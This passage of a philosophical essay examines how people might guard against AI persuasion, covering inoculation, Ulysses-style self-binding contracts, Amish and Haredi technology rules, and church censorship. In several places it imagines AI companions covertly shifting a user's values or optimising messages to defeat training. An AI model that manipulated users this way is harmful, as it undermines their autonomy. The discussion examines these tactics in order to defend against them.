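The philosopher Shannon Vallor made a similar argument about morality in 2015, and *Rage against the authority machines* (Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, 2024) applies it to AI advisers. People become good at moral judgment by repeatedly working out what matters in particular situations. If a machine does this for them, they lose the skill, a process Vallor calls moral deskilling. Losing the ability to read a map may not matter to someone with a phone, but Vallor thinks losing moral skill would diminish people even if the machine always gave good advice, because moral skill contributes to a good character.

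Landes, Voinea and Uszkai recommend advisers that ask questions and help users see reasons for themselves. They point out that professional Go players improved after studying how AI plays, so contact with a more capable system can build skill. But a Go player, unlike someone weighing a moral argument, soon finds out whether a new move works.

The evidence from fractions and reading makes moral deskilling plausible but doesn't establish it. Screening also differs from supplying answers, since the schoolteacher still has to think about every message she receives. She loses practice at spotting manipulation, which the experiments by Liu and colleagues didn't measure.

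### When to train and when to shelter

Training is better than insulation when participants will meet persuaders anyway, can check much of what they hear, and can refresh their training every few weeks. Training also lets good objections reach them. Insulation is better when a single mistake, such as giving away an inheritance, would be hard to undo, or when the persuader is too strong for training to help.

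AI may already be approaching that strength. *Levers* estimates a shift of 15.9 points for the most persuasive AI. If a warning halved that shift, about 8 points would remain, so a warned person facing that AI would move almost as far as an unwarned person facing an average one. A persuader could also test thousands of messages on people who have had the training and keep whichever still work. In McGuire's experiment, an attack with only two new objections got past refutations that had stopped the old ones.

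Practice against AI has had limited success, even among experts. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, elite debaters matched their AI opponent only after the researchers handicapped it. The debaters were trying to out-persuade the AI rather than resist it, so this is only indirect evidence about resistance.

The two methods can be combined. The administrator might shelter the schoolteacher while she first works out her view, then gradually expose her to opponents before she leaves, much as some Amish communities let young people see some of the outside world before they commit to the church. Because the effects of training fade within weeks, most of it should come near the end of her stay, with boosters afterward. If a manipulative message reaches her early by mistake, the administrator can still give her a defence against it, since McGuire found that defences worked about as well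 after an attack as before it, at least within a single session.

In this final stage, people who believe the objections should present them at full strength. Weakened versions would teach her to dismiss views she has never properly heard. The administrator also shouldn't follow most inoculation experiments in measuring success by how little she changes her mind, because a good objection ought to change it.

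This sequence depends on her eventually resisting persuasion well enough to leave. If persuaders improve faster than training does, she may never reach that point, and each extra year of shelter could leave her less practised. In that case, the administrator could lift the limits on human persuaders first and keep those on AI systems. She would then practise regularly against persuaders she has some chance of resisting, though some of them would be repeating arguments an AI had written for them.

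## Binding oneself in advance

Training may never make the schoolteacher able to resist every persuader, so while she still trusts her own judgment, she can also limit what she can do later. This is self-binding, and an arrangement for doing it is called a Ulysses contract. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore any pleas to untie him. He also blocks their ears with wax, so the people who could release him never hear the song.

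The social theorist Jon Elster gave the best-known account of self-binding. As Verbeek explains in *Rational Self-Commitment*, Elster holds that people bind themselves when they act now to remove some of their later options, and when doing so is easier than choosing well later without help. In *Ulysses Revisited* (2000), Elster says that people bind themselves against passion, changes in their preferences and inconsistency over time. They can remove an option, attach a penalty to it, delay it, or keep themselves from learning that it exists.

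A promise is different because it leaves the options in place. If the schoolteacher promises her sister not to give away her inheritance, she can still give it away, and her sister can release her from the promise. A habit also leaves the options in place, although it can make one less tempting. If an administrator locks up her money without asking her, she loses the same options but has not bound herself.

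Deciding in advance also differs from binding oneself. Verbeek argues that if Ulysses decides on the way home to walk past a bar, the decision gives him a reason to keep walking, even if he prefers the bar once his friends call out. But he may reconsider if he learns something new. A persuader can always supply something new, so the schoolteacher may want a stronger constraint than a decision.

### Why the earlier judgment should win

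The argument for obeying a Ulysses contract runs as follows:

1. I foresee influence that will distort my judgment.
2. I judge better now than I will under that influence.
3. So my present instructions should prevail over my later ones.

In *Ulysses Unbound* (2026), Pelc describes asking graduate students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. Homer's sailors have a good answer, because the goddess Circe has warned Ulysses that the Sirens' song kills those who follow it. They can rely on her warning without deciding whether they prefer the Ulysses who gave the order or the one begging to be untied.

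Expecting to change one's mind does not by itself justify binding oneself in advance. Verbeek's example is Mark, an 11-year-old who finds girls "yucky" but has noticed that slightly older boys do not. Mark can predict his preferences will change, but he has no reason to think his judgment will get worse, so he would be foolish to bind himself to avoid girls for life.

The schoolteacher may be in both situations at once. Suppose she thinks there is a 12% chance that good arguments will change her mind about animals this year, and a 4% chance that manipulation will. A contract that stopped her from ever acting on a new view would block three good changes for every bad one. It would be worth signing only if a bad change did more than three times as much harm as a good change did good. A contract that only made her wait would do much less harm when the change was good, but it would also protect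 her less when the change was bad.

### The Russian nobleman

The philosopher Derek Parfit described a case in 1984 that tests whether a person's earlier judgment should prevail over a later one. A young socialist in nineteenth-century Russia will inherit vast estates in several years. He means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks her to, and to regard the man who asks as his "corrupted later self". In middle age he asks for her consent, and she refuses.

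Parfit thinks the wife is right, and Beck explains the reasoning in *Parfit and the Russians* (1989). For Parfit, someone remains the same person over time through a chain of psychological connections, such as memories and intentions, which weaken over the years. If they become weak enough, the older man counts as a different self. Only the young man could release his wife from her promise, and by then he no longer exists.

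Beck objects that Parfit also thinks nobody can bind another person by a promise. If the older man is a different self, the young man had no right to sign away the older man's land. The wife has also changed over those years, so by the same reasoning she may no longer be the self who promised. Beck adds that the older man has kept many of his memories, projects and traits, so he should keep some of his right to release her from her promise.

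This objection only partly applies to the schoolteacher because she already owns her inheritance, whereas the Russian gave away land that only his older self would receive. It still applies if she tries to restrict what she may read in twenty years.

The case also gives no reason to think the young man judges better than his older self. Suppose he were a reactionary who feared growing sympathetic to the peasants, and he signed a document to keep them from getting the land. His wife's refusal would look much worse, although the argument for it would be the same. I suspect readers who side with her in Parfit's version do so largely because they think the peasants should have the land.

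### When the later self cannot judge

Dementia seems to offer a clearer case, because the later self has lost abilities that the earlier one had. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed a woman called Margo, who had Alzheimer's disease and seemed very happy. Suppose that, while well, she had signed a directive refusing treatment for any life-threatening illness she developed after becoming demented. Dworkin thought doctors should obey it. He distinguished people's interest in pleasant experiences from their interest in living by their convictions about what makes a life good. Margo could still enjoy herself, but she could no longer form or revise such convictions, so he thought her earlier ones kept their authority.

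The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser disagreed, arguing that people who sign directives often know little about what living with dementia will be like and may imagine it as worse than it is. Doctors who followed the directive would be letting a contented woman die because of concerns she no longer has. Dresser would give more weight to how the patient is doing now.

*New VSED Advance Directive* takes a position closer to Dworkin's. It considers directives that tell carers to stop offering food and drink by mouth in late dementia, and argues that a patient who reaches for food has not revoked her directive, because revoking a directive requires understanding it. It also argues that she has not changed her mind about surviving into advanced dementia, because she has only expressed an immediate desire.

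Even if Dworkin is right about Margo, his argument gives little support for binding the schoolteacher. After a year of talking with a persuasive AI, she will still understand what she signed and may be able to criticize it better than when she signed it. *The ethics of anti-love drugs qua precommitment strategy* distinguishes a healthcare directive, which governs someone who can no longer decide, from a gambler's self-imposed casino ban, which binds someone who will still be competent when he wants to go in. The schoolteacher's case is closer to the gambler's. *Is There an Ethical Dilemma in Xenotransplantation?* applies a stricter standard. It argues that people who receive animal organs and must accept long-term infection controls cannot be held to a Ulysses contract because they do not expect any period of impaired judgment.

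### Changes that nobody can judge beforehand

Some experiences change what people value in ways they cannot assess in advance. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls these transformative, and uses having a first child as an example. Someone without children cannot know what it will be like to have one, and the child may change what they care about. They cannot choose by comparing how well each life would satisfy their preferences, because they do not know what those preferences will be. Paul suggests they instead ask whether they want to discover who they would become.

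*Consent in flux* (2026) describes a similar problem in trials of brain implants. A volunteer agrees at the start that surgeons will remove the device when the trial ends, but after living with it, she wants to keep it. The paper argues that no one should presume she has become less autonomous just because the device changed her preferences. If she is still competent, her present wish should ordinarily carry substantial weight.

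Agnes Callard's account of aspiration goes further, because an aspiring person expects her later judgment to be better. Someone who takes a music class to learn to love classical music knows that she does not yet appreciate it, and she wants to improve her taste. The schoolteacher is in the same position if she enters a protected environment because she thinks she has not yet understood what animals are owed. It would make little sense for her to tell everyone to enforce the view she arrived with.

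But people who join a cult may also say they are learning to see what they cannot yet appreciate. Neither Paul's account nor Callard's gives the schoolteacher a way to recognize a bad teacher beforehand. She has a better case for restricting how she may change her mind than for restricting what she may conclude. For example, she could refuse secret AI advisers.

### What happens when people bind themselves

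People with bipolar disorder have unusually good reason to expect that their judgment will get worse at times. Some write self-binding directives, which tell clinicians to overrule them if they refuse treatment during a future severe episode. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das et al., 2021) analysed explanations from 565 people with the condition in the UK. Of these, 82% endorsed the idea, and 89% of the supporters said that their thinking became distorted when they were unwell. One wrote, "It is my well views and opinions that should be acted upon."

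Another 12% rejected the idea. Two-fifths of them said their thinking when unwell could be valid, and a similar share objected on grounds such as human rights. About half had practical worries about writing and applying the directives. Only 5.6% of the people the researchers contacted completed the wider survey, so its respondents may have been unusually interested in planning ahead. *Why have I not been told about this?* reports that, in the same survey, people who trusted mental health services were more likely to be interested in self-binding.

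A person with bipolar disorder can recover from one episode, look back on it, and write instructions for the next. The schoolteacher may never have this opportunity, because if an AI changes her values and they stay changed, she will look back on the change with her new values.

Most evidence on the effects of psychiatric directives concerns a milder kind, in which patients record their preferences without asking to be overruled. *Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission* (Tinland, Loubière and colleagues, 2022) followed 394 French patients whom hospitals had recently admitted against their will. The researchers offered half of them help from a peer worker, someone with personal experience of mental illness, in writing a directive. Over the next year, 27.0% of that group had a compulsory admission, compared with 39.9% of the others.

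The directives may not have caused most of this difference. Only 107 of the 196 people in the first group completed one, and only 29 used it in a crisis. Meeting a peer worker, or thinking through the early signs of a relapse, may have helped on its own. The share admitted to hospital for any reason was also similar, at 35.7% and 39.9%, so some patients may have been admitted voluntarily instead. Tinland and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of five earlier trials in which advance statements cut the risk of compulsory admission by 25%. But *Zero Tolerance for Coercion?* reports that across six trials, shared decision-making, a broader practice that includes crisis plans, had only a weak association with fewer compulsory admissions.

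In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin tested whether people would bind themselves in advance by offering 710 clients of a Philippine bank a savings account they could not draw on until they reached a date or balance they had chosen. The account paid no extra interest, but 202 people opened one, and most of them also bought a locked money box that only the bank could open. After a year, savings had grown by 81 percentage points more in the group offered the account than in the control group, a difference of about $8 per person. This result was significant only at the 10% level, and half of the new accounts never received a second deposit.

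Clients whose accounts matured seem to have been glad of the restriction. By the end of the year, 110 accounts had reached their chosen date, and in 109 of them the clients left the money in and renewed. But people can also choose a commitment that harms them. In another Philippine experiment, described in John's *When Commitment Fails*, clients chose their own savings plan and their own penalty for missing payments, and 55% defaulted and lost money, possibly because they set penalties too low to keep themselves to the plan. According to Innovations for Poverty Action, John reviewed other commitment studies and found that often more than half of the people who signed up did not follow through.

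Limits on phone use come closest to controlling what information reaches someone. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, studied about 2,000 American adults and gave some of them an app that could block other apps after a daily limit. Participants chose their own limits, and any change took effect the next day. Over 12 weeks, those with access to the limits spent 22 fewer minutes a day (16%) on social media and browsing. Nobody paid them to set limits, but 78% set ones that constrained their use and kept using them into the final weeks. They would have given up an average of $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks.

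In *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) walked participants through setting limits that matched their own ideal use, and they think offering the limit-setting feature alone would have had less effect. They also paid another group to cut back for three weeks. Six weeks after the payments ended, that group still spent 12 minutes a day less than the control group, which shows the effect of habit, since nothing was stopping them any longer.

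In these experiments, people knew from long experience what they wanted to resist, and the researchers could measure success in pesos or minutes. Someone who wants to spend less time on Instagram does not expect to learn from using it that she was wrong to want this. The schoolteacher, however, has to allow for the possibility that the influence she is guarding against would lead her to the right view.

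### A contract against AI influence

Suppose the schoolteacher is about to spend a year discussing animals with people and AI systems. She puts her inheritance in an account that needs a second signature, and writes this contract:

1. This contract applies whenever I ask to spend more than $5,000 of my inheritance because of a view about animals, whatever that view is.
2. When it applies, the money stays where it is for 90 days. During that time, my devices will block private conversations with AI systems about animals. I may read published arguments on any side and talk with anyone in person.
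3. Ruth and Daniel hold the second signature together. They disagree with each other about animals, gain nothing from my decision, and will not discuss it with any AI system.
4. After 90 days, they must sign if I still want to go ahead, have reread every message I received on the subject, and have answered the objections of someone who disagrees with me. They may not refuse because they dislike my conclusion.
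5. They may release money early for a medical or family emergency if I show them a document that proves it. They must write down their reasons.
6. Any change to this contract, whether it makes the terms looser or stricter, takes effect 90 days after I ask for it.
7. The contract ends after one year. I can renew it only by signing again after 30 days without private AI conversations about animals.

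The contract delays her decision without protecting the view she started with, so it avoids the Russian's mistake. The wait is 90 days because most of an AI's persuasive effect seems to fade in that time. Ruth and Daniel avoid AI advice for the same reason the sailors plugged their ears with wax. The emergency rule resembles the Philippine bank's, which required a hospital bill, a death certificate or proof that the client had moved away. No client used the bank's rule in the first six months.

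According to *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making*, Swiss doctors may depart from an advance directive if they reasonably doubt that it reflects the patient's free will or current wishes, and they must record why. The schoolteacher could include the same duty to record reasons in her contract. But an exception for her current wishes would defeat the contract's purpose, because it is meant for times when an AI may have changed those wishes.

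Some attacks would get past these rules. A persuader could start before she signs, then encourage her to write a stricter contract that protects her new view. The rule on changes slows this down only if the first contract is already in force. An AI companion could spend the year strengthening her conviction and then wait out the 90 days, because the contract does not limit AI conversations until she asks to spend money. Ruth and Daniel could also abuse their position, as could anyone who holds the key.

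### Telling drift from progress

A deeper problem, which better drafting would not solve, is that the contract cannot distinguish between the ways the schoolteacher's values might change. In one version of her year, she visits farms, argues with a vet, reads widely and comes to think that insects matter morally. In another, an AI companion working for a campaign leads her to the same conclusion through hundreds of friendly remarks, each reasonable by itself. Either way, she comes to Ruth and Daniel after 90 days with the same view, arguments and calm, and the contract releases the money. If it had required them to refuse whenever her values had changed greatly, it would have blocked the money in both cases.

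The saved messages might show that one adviser had done most of the talking, but Ruth and Daniel would find it as hard as an AI guardian would to tell a manipulator from a vet with good reasons. How someone came to a view is some evidence about whether the view is true, but many people have learned something true from a friend with an agenda.

A clause telling a trusted AI to protect her from value drift would be hard to apply, because the AI would have to identify which changes she would endorse after careful thought, and she has set aside the year to find that out. The AI could compare her new values with the ones she had when she signed, but then every large improvement would look like drift. If a man who was sure that wives should obey their husbands had signed such a clause in 1950, his assistant would have shielded him from decades of good arguments. The AI could instead ask whether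 she now endorses the change, but she would say yes in both versions of her year.

Dai raised this danger in his written exchange with Christiano. He imagined people facing AI persuasion and a rapidly changing world who ask their AI systems to protect them from value drift, but who can't tell drift from philosophical progress. He saw this as one way a failure could become permanent, because the protection would also block the arguments that could correct it.

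Christiano accepted that a protected civilization might have to decide which changes count as undesirable drift. He thought this problem was largely separate from making AI do what its users want. If so, even a perfectly obedient AI would apply only whatever test of drift the schoolteacher could give it.

She can reduce the damage from a mistaken test by keeping her instructions temporary and acting in stages. For example, she could allow herself to give away a tenth of the inheritance each year that she still holds her new view. If an AI had misled her and she found out after two years, she would have lost a fifth of the money. If her new view was right, the animals would still get help, but most of it would come years late. Acting in stages works for money because she can divide it. It works less well for deciding whom to trust or what to care about, because a small change there can alter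 how she judges the next one.

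## Communities that restrict technology

The schoolteacher's contract binds one person for a year, but some religious communities have limited the outside influences on all their members for generations. They are the closest thing to a full-scale protected environment that anyone can study. The comparison is imperfect because these communities want to keep a way of life, whereas the schoolteacher wants to find out whether her values should change.

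The Amish are the best-known community that restricts technology. They travel by horse and buggy, and their tradition goes back to Swiss Anabaptists of the sixteenth century. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) estimates that 421,200 Amish lived in North America in June 2026, 32% more than in 2017. They belong to 3,285 church districts, most with 20 to 40 households, and rules vary by district.

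### How a district decides on a device

Wetmore argues in *Amish Technology* (2007) that the Amish require everything they use to reinforce their tradition, culture and religion. They do not object to technology as such. A district's rules, called the Ordnung, are mostly unwritten, and members review them twice a year before communion. Nolt explains in *You hold the whole world in your hand* that every baptized man and woman has a vote, so a bishop cannot decide alone. But the bishop controls the agenda and can delay a change or quietly ignore one already under way. Anyone who wants a change has to argue for it, although members have more freedom to experiment with devices that no existing custom covers.

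Kevin Kelly's *Amish Hackers*, published on The Technium, describes how the Amish usually try out a new technology. Someone who likes gadgets asks the bishop for permission to try one, and the bishop agrees on condition that he give it up if the church decides it is hurting him or others. The neighbours then watch what happens, and the bishop can withdraw permission even years later. In a trial of credit cards, some farmers ran up debts and their families had to rescue them, so the elders ruled against the cards. The use of mobile phones reportedly began with two ministers who worked as building contractors and had to leave the phones in their hired drivers' vans.

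The resulting rule often lets people use something without owning it. An Amish man may hire a driver but not buy a car, so he has to depend on somebody else and plan his trips. Nolt thinks this is the purpose of the rule, because the Amish believe the main danger of technology is its power to make individuals self-sufficient. Rules also vary by place. They are strictest in schools, then in homes. A builder may use tools on a distant site that he could not use in a workshop at home.

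Some rules work by limiting the power supply. Many Amish workshops run their saws and sanders on compressed air from a diesel engine. Peaceful Societies, in a summary of Wetmore's article, quotes a minister's joke that no Amish person has yet worked out how to run a television with an air compressor. A district that allows only compressed air does not have to inspect every appliance. But if it allows inverters, which produce ordinary household current, a member who needs one for an adding machine could also plug in a television.

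### A century of telephones

Telephone companies competed for farmers' business in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, at the start of the twentieth century. The title of *Sinful Network or Divine Service* (Umble, 2003) comes from the two sides of the local argument over the telephone. A journalist wrote that it "renders a divine service" in sickness and emergencies, while a religious tract called it "a sinful network".

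Some Amish families installed telephones on party lines shared by several households. According to an Old Order man's account in Invention & Technology's *Shunning The Telephone*, around 1910 two women gossiped over the telephone about a third, who had picked up her own receiver and heard them. The quarrel came before the church, and the ministers decided that people who used telephones this way had better not have them. Some members refused to give theirs up, and the church lost a fifth of its membership in the split that followed. The telephone may not have been the main cause, as the group that left puts more weight on its unwillingness to shun people the church had cast out.

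Amish families still needed to call doctors and customers, so they put up shared telephones at the ends of farm lanes. *Technological Prudence* (Miller, 2011) describes a Maryland farmer who shares a landline with two other families and walks two minutes from his house to use it. The walk discourages idle calls but not urgent ones. Some Amish shops advertise a best time to call, such as 6:30 to 7:00 in the morning, when the owner is beside the telephone.

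Amish builders began using mobile phones in the early 1990s, and Nolt thinks most districts would gradually have accepted the phones if they could only make calls. Texting, cameras and, after 2007, fast internet access changed the debate. In 2014, an Amish businessman told young people in Lancaster County that individuals cannot consistently make good choices alone. In Nolt's account of the talk, an internet phone makes those choices private, so the community can no longer help with them.

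Some Amish districts have since replaced mobile phones with a box that connects an ordinary handset to the cellular network but cannot send texts or open websites. In *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over*, Ems describes a version for building crews, mounted in a plywood case and powered from a van's cigarette lighter. The crew shares it, everyone can hear the calls, and it is too bulky to hide in a pocket. Ems also repeatedly met people who owned mobile phones even though their churches forbade it, and she regards this as part of how communities negotiate a rule rather than as simple hypocrisy.

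### Certified phones and calls to a chatbot

Strictly Orthodox, or Haredi, Jews mostly live in towns and cities, where distance gives them little protection, so their rabbis rely more on certifying products. In Israel, a rabbinical committee approves "kosher" phones that make calls but cannot send texts or browse the web. Phone companies give these lines recognizable numbers, so a school can tell from a parent's number whether the family has an approved phone. People who need the internet for work are expected to use a filter that their own rabbis accept, and the accepted filters vary by group.

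This arrangement gives the certifiers considerable power. Critics of the Israeli committee complained that it blocked help lines for victims of abuse. In 2022, the communications minister, Yoaz Hendel, moved to let people keep a kosher number on an unrestricted phone. Haredi leaders objected because people could no longer tell from the number which kind of phone someone had, and the next government set about reversing the change. Members of an Amish district can vote at a meeting to change a rule, but Haredi families have no comparable vote on the committee's list.

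Some people can already use AI without breaking their community's rules about devices. The New York Magazine article *Why the Amish Are Falling in Love With AI* (2026) describes an Amish family in Holmes County, Ohio, including Lewis Wengerd, whose church bans smartphones. Amish America's *1-800-CHATGPT* recounts that when he needed to research an excavating machine, he called ChatGPT's telephone number from his flip phone. The smartphone ban had kept the internet out because a plain phone could only reach other people, but now it can also reach an AI that will discuss almost any subject.

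Few Amish people have done this so far. Marcus Yoder, of a local Amish and Mennonite heritage centre, estimates that fewer than half of the Holmes County Amish have web access and that fewer than 10% of those have tried generative AI. In a settlement of about 40,000, that is under 2,000 people. They mostly use it for business, such as reviewing contracts and improving emails, though Daniel Wengerd, a minister, also used it to help with a love letter to his wife. "We're not just opening the door to anything," he told the magazine, a remark Dupré repeats in *Amish Romance*. Some Haredi leaders have been stricter. In 2023, rabbis of the Skver Hasidic group in New York State forbade their followers to use AI in any form, which would rule out a call like Lewis Wengerd's.

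### What high retention shows

Elizabethtown College estimates that, on average, at least 85% of Amish children join the church as young adults. Retention estimates from the 1960s were lower. One Pennsylvania church lost 30% of its young people, and other reports put losses as high as 50%. Population growth is weaker evidence than retention that Amish life is appealing. Amish couples have at least five children on average, so the church could roughly replace each generation even if three in five children left.

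Amish teenagers get some choice. At about 16, many enter a period called rumspringa, when they spend more time with friends and the church's rules bind them less because they are not yet baptized. Some buy phones or drive cars, while others do little more than attend supervised singing evenings. Those who never join the church can usually keep in touch with their families. Baptism makes leaving harder, because new members promise to obey the Ordnung for life, and the church can excommunicate and shun them if they break that promise. Ems, who admires much about Amish life, says shunning can be devastating.

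An 85% retention rate shows that most young people are not both desperate to leave and able to do so, but it doesn't show how many would join if leaving were easy. Suppose 60% would join even if they had finished high school, had friends and a job outside, and did not risk growing apart from their parents, while another 25% join because those conditions aren't met. The retention rate would be the same as if all 85% had joined freely. Any assessment should also count the benefits of staying, such as living near family, which many Amish people value.

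David, a buggy maker's teenage son, told Kelly that when deciding whether to join, he thought about whether his future children would grow up without restrictions, and he "could not imagine it". That is a sincere reason for joining, but it may also reflect how little he had seen of families who live differently.

### Who chooses for the children

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972) concerned an earlier stage of the same choice. Wisconsin required children to attend school until 16. Jonas Yoder and two other fathers kept their children, aged 14 and 15, out of school after the eighth grade because they believed high school would expose them to worldly values and endanger their salvation. A county court fined each father $5.

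The Supreme Court sided with the fathers on grounds of religious freedom. Wisconsin argued that exempting Amish parents might let some of them deny their children a choice between Amish life and the outside world. Chief Justice Burger answered that two more years of compulsory schooling would itself largely influence, if not determine, the child's religious future. He added that the case concerned the parents' rights, since the state had prosecuted them and nobody had shown that the children disagreed.

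Justice Douglas wrote that "it is the student's judgment, not his parents', that is essential." He dissented in part, because only one of the children, Frieda Yoder, had testified. She said she had left school because of her own religion, so Douglas joined the judgment for her father. He wanted new hearings for the other two children, who might hope to become a pianist, an astronaut or an oceanographer.

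Burger was right that the state had no neutral option, because high school changes people too. But wrongly exempting a child from school is harder to correct than wrongly requiring her to attend. A high-school graduate can still ask to join the Amish, though she may no longer want to. A woman who left school at 14 and wants to be an oceanographer has years of study to make up, and Douglas's hearings would at least have let her speak before she left. Justice White, who voted with the majority, found the question close for a similar reason. He thought the state could legitimately prepare children for a life they might later choose, and said the case would be very different if the parents had refused all schooling.

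The ruling would not help most designers of a protected environment. Burger wrote that if the Amish had rejected modern values for philosophical and personal reasons, as Thoreau did at Walden Pond, the Constitution's religion clauses would not have protected them. He also relied on the Amish's three-century record, which he said few other groups could match. The Court relied on *Yoder* as recently as 2025, when it sided with religious parents in Maryland who wanted their children excused from lessons using LGBTQ-themed storybooks. But a secular group of families who withdrew to think about ethics would have a much weaker claim to keep their children out of school, a problem that adults who enter alone for a year would not face.

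### Enclaves that might never open

Amish parents have to work hard and give up money and convenience to keep the outside world at a distance. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2025 that AI could remove the need for both the effort and the sacrifice. His argument assumes that AI stays under human control, power remains spread out, and everyone receives enough to live on.

Even then, he expects the outside world to become more frightening. AI could test new cultural and political ideas as fast as it can produce media. Manipulators now put their best efforts into targeting the very rich, but cheap AI labour would make it worth studying everyone. Parents would often be right to fear letting their children loose in that world.

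Advanced AI would make it easier for a community to isolate itself. Shlegeris imagines a pastor asking an AI how to keep his congregation faithful and getting an excellent plan. An AI could also write thousands of gripping novels that fit a church's values, teach advanced calculus without mentioning evolution, and read every message a child receives. Families who no longer needed jobs would lose little by cutting themselves off. If medicine stopped people from dying of old age, the elders who made the rules could still be enforcing them a thousand years later.

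Many of Shlegeris's friends are more optimistic because they think people who considered all the arguments carefully would want their beliefs to follow the evidence, and so would choose openness. He replies that most people, if forced to choose, would keep a belief central to their identity and drop the principle of believing what a wiser version of themselves would believe. He predicts that if an AI told them their faith was unfounded, they would switch to an AI that didn't say so.

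The history of the telephone supports part of his argument. Much of the pressure on the Amish to allow phones came from work. Builders had to make calls from the site, and business owners argued during and after the 2009 recession that they could not compete without mobile phones. If nobody needed customers, a district could refuse the next device and lose very little.

Other parts of that history count against permanent enclaves. Communities with firm rules still disagree about how to apply them. The Lancaster church split around 1910, and church conflict is one of the reasons people found new Amish settlements. There were 43 new settlements in the past year. An AI filter would enforce whatever its owners agreed on, but they would have to keep agreeing. The prediction that elders will rule for a thousand years also depends on a medical advance that may not come. Without it, each generation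 of parents would have to win over their children, although AI would make that easier too.

Shlegeris and his friends are partly answering different questions. His friends may be right about what the pastor's congregation would conclude after idealized deliberation, but he may also be right that the congregation will never begin it. Neither side has much direct evidence. The Amish deliberate about technology more regularly than most people and have not chosen openness. But they deliberate after promising to submit to the church, so their decisions are weak evidence of what they would choose if that promise were also in question.

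### What a protected environment could borrow

Shared and visible access is the easiest feature of these communities to copy. The schoolteacher could talk with an AI at a terminal in a common room, where others can hear, and have no assistant on her own phone. It would then be harder for an AI companion to befriend her over a year without anyone noticing. But she would also lose the privacy to try out an unpopular thought, so the environment might need a private room without AI for reading and writing.

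Revocable trials would be harder to adapt to a protected environment. An administrator could let three participants use a new AI adviser for a month, then ask everyone whether to keep it. The Amish could judge credit cards this way because debt is easy to recognize, but a change in values is harder to recognize as harm. If the adviser had won over the three who tried it, they would vote to keep it and might persuade the others. The people who judge the trial should therefore include some who have had little contact with the adviser or its users.

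An Amish district judges a device by whether it strengthens the community, and treats a young person's departure as a loss. A protected environment for moral reflection would need a completely different test, because this one would keep out whatever might change participants' minds, including good arguments. The environment would also have to let people leave without penalty, have them renew their consent instead of taking a vow for life, and require no more proof for new conclusions than for existing ones.

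The Amish can also watch how a device affects their non-Amish neighbours, or the next district, before deciding whether to allow it. A single protected environment that held all of humanity under one set of rules would lack this advantage, because there would be no other community to observe.

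## What censorship meant to protect people did

Amish adults promise to live under their church's rules, but churches and governments have also restricted people's reading without asking them. They often did so to protect rulers from criticism. Some censors sincerely wanted to protect readers, and their record is more relevant here because the administrator of a protected environment would have the same aim.

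Plato made an early case for such protection in the *Republic*, written around 375 BC. Socrates, designing an ideal city, argues that it should supervise the stories its future guardians hear as children, because the young are easily moulded, cannot tell an allegory from a literal account, and keep the opinions they absorb early. Storytellers should drop the tales in which gods fight and deceive one another. Even if such a tale were true, only a few people should hear it, in secret, after a sacrifice costly enough to limit their number. Socrates compares growing up among bad images to grazing in a bad pasture, where a little each day adds up to great harm that nobody notices. Dai's patient AI companion would also do its harm gradually and unnoticed.

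Plato also delays exposure. Students in his city begin philosophical argument at about thirty, because younger people treat it as a game, refute everyone and end up believing nothing. He also allows a kind of appeal, inviting poetry's defenders to argue for its return. But all of this depends on rulers who know what is good, and Plato assumes the city has them. The schoolteacher is an adult, and her administrator may know no more than she does about what people owe animals.

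### The Index and its licences

The Catholic Church ran the largest system of this kind. Pope Paul IV issued the first Roman Index of Prohibited Books in 1559, during the struggle with Protestantism, and the Church abolished the Index only in 1966. Catholic Answers' *Censorship of Books* gives the traditional justification that authorities have a duty to protect their subjects from "the ravages of a pernicious press". When booksellers complained about their losses in 1559, Cardinal Ghislieri replied that people willingly burn the goods in infected houses during a plague.

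According to the historian Hannah Marcus's *Escaping the Index of Prohibited Books* (2020), the list named nearly 600 authors and sorted its bans into three classes. The first covered everything written by heretics, including all Protestants. The second covered particular books by authors who were not heretics, and the third covered anonymous books. Because the first class applied to all of an author's books, it banned Conrad Gessner's book on fish along with Luther's theology. Forty-seven of the authors were physicians, nearly all listed for their religion rather than their medicine.

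Italian doctors objected at once that they could not work without these books. Professors in Bologna sent Rome long lists of medical works they wanted exempted. The pope's theologian refused to license the whole university and told doctors to apply one by one for the books they most needed. Ippolito Salviani, the pope's own physician, wrote to the naturalist Ulisse Aldrovandi, "I know that they will give me a license." Aldrovandi later received licences too, but apparently only after he had lost part of his library to the fire.

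The Church also permitted many books after expurgation, which meant inking out, pasting over or cutting away the offending parts. In one medical bibliography, a censor crossed out the single word "useful" where it praised the Protestant botanist Leonhart Fuchs. By 1670, the physician Francesco Redi held an Inquisition licence to keep many prohibited books and could joke to a Medici patron that such books would cost him his soul. Marcus (2020) argues in *Forbidden Knowledge* that censorship kept books from most people but, paradoxically, also brought doctors and churchmen together to discuss in detail what was in them and what they were good for.

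The licences corrected some of the Index's mistakes, but mainly for educated men who could show a professional need. Prohibited religious books remained off limits even to them. A protected environment that copied this system might give a vet access to restricted papers on pig anatomy and still withhold the argument that farming pigs is wrong. She could explain why she needs the papers, but would find it much harder to show beforehand that she needs an argument that might change her mind about what matters.

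### Copernicus in 1616 and 1620

Nicolaus Copernicus's *On the Revolutions of the Heavenly Spheres* (1543) described the earth as moving around a motionless sun. In February 1616, theologians advising the Inquisition called the idea of a motionless sun foolish and formally heretical. The Inquisition filed their opinion away and issued no formal condemnation, as *The Inquisition's Semicolon* (2014) points out, though people often take the opinion for the Church's verdict. The public ruling came on 5 March from the Congregation of the Index, the cardinals in charge of book censorship.

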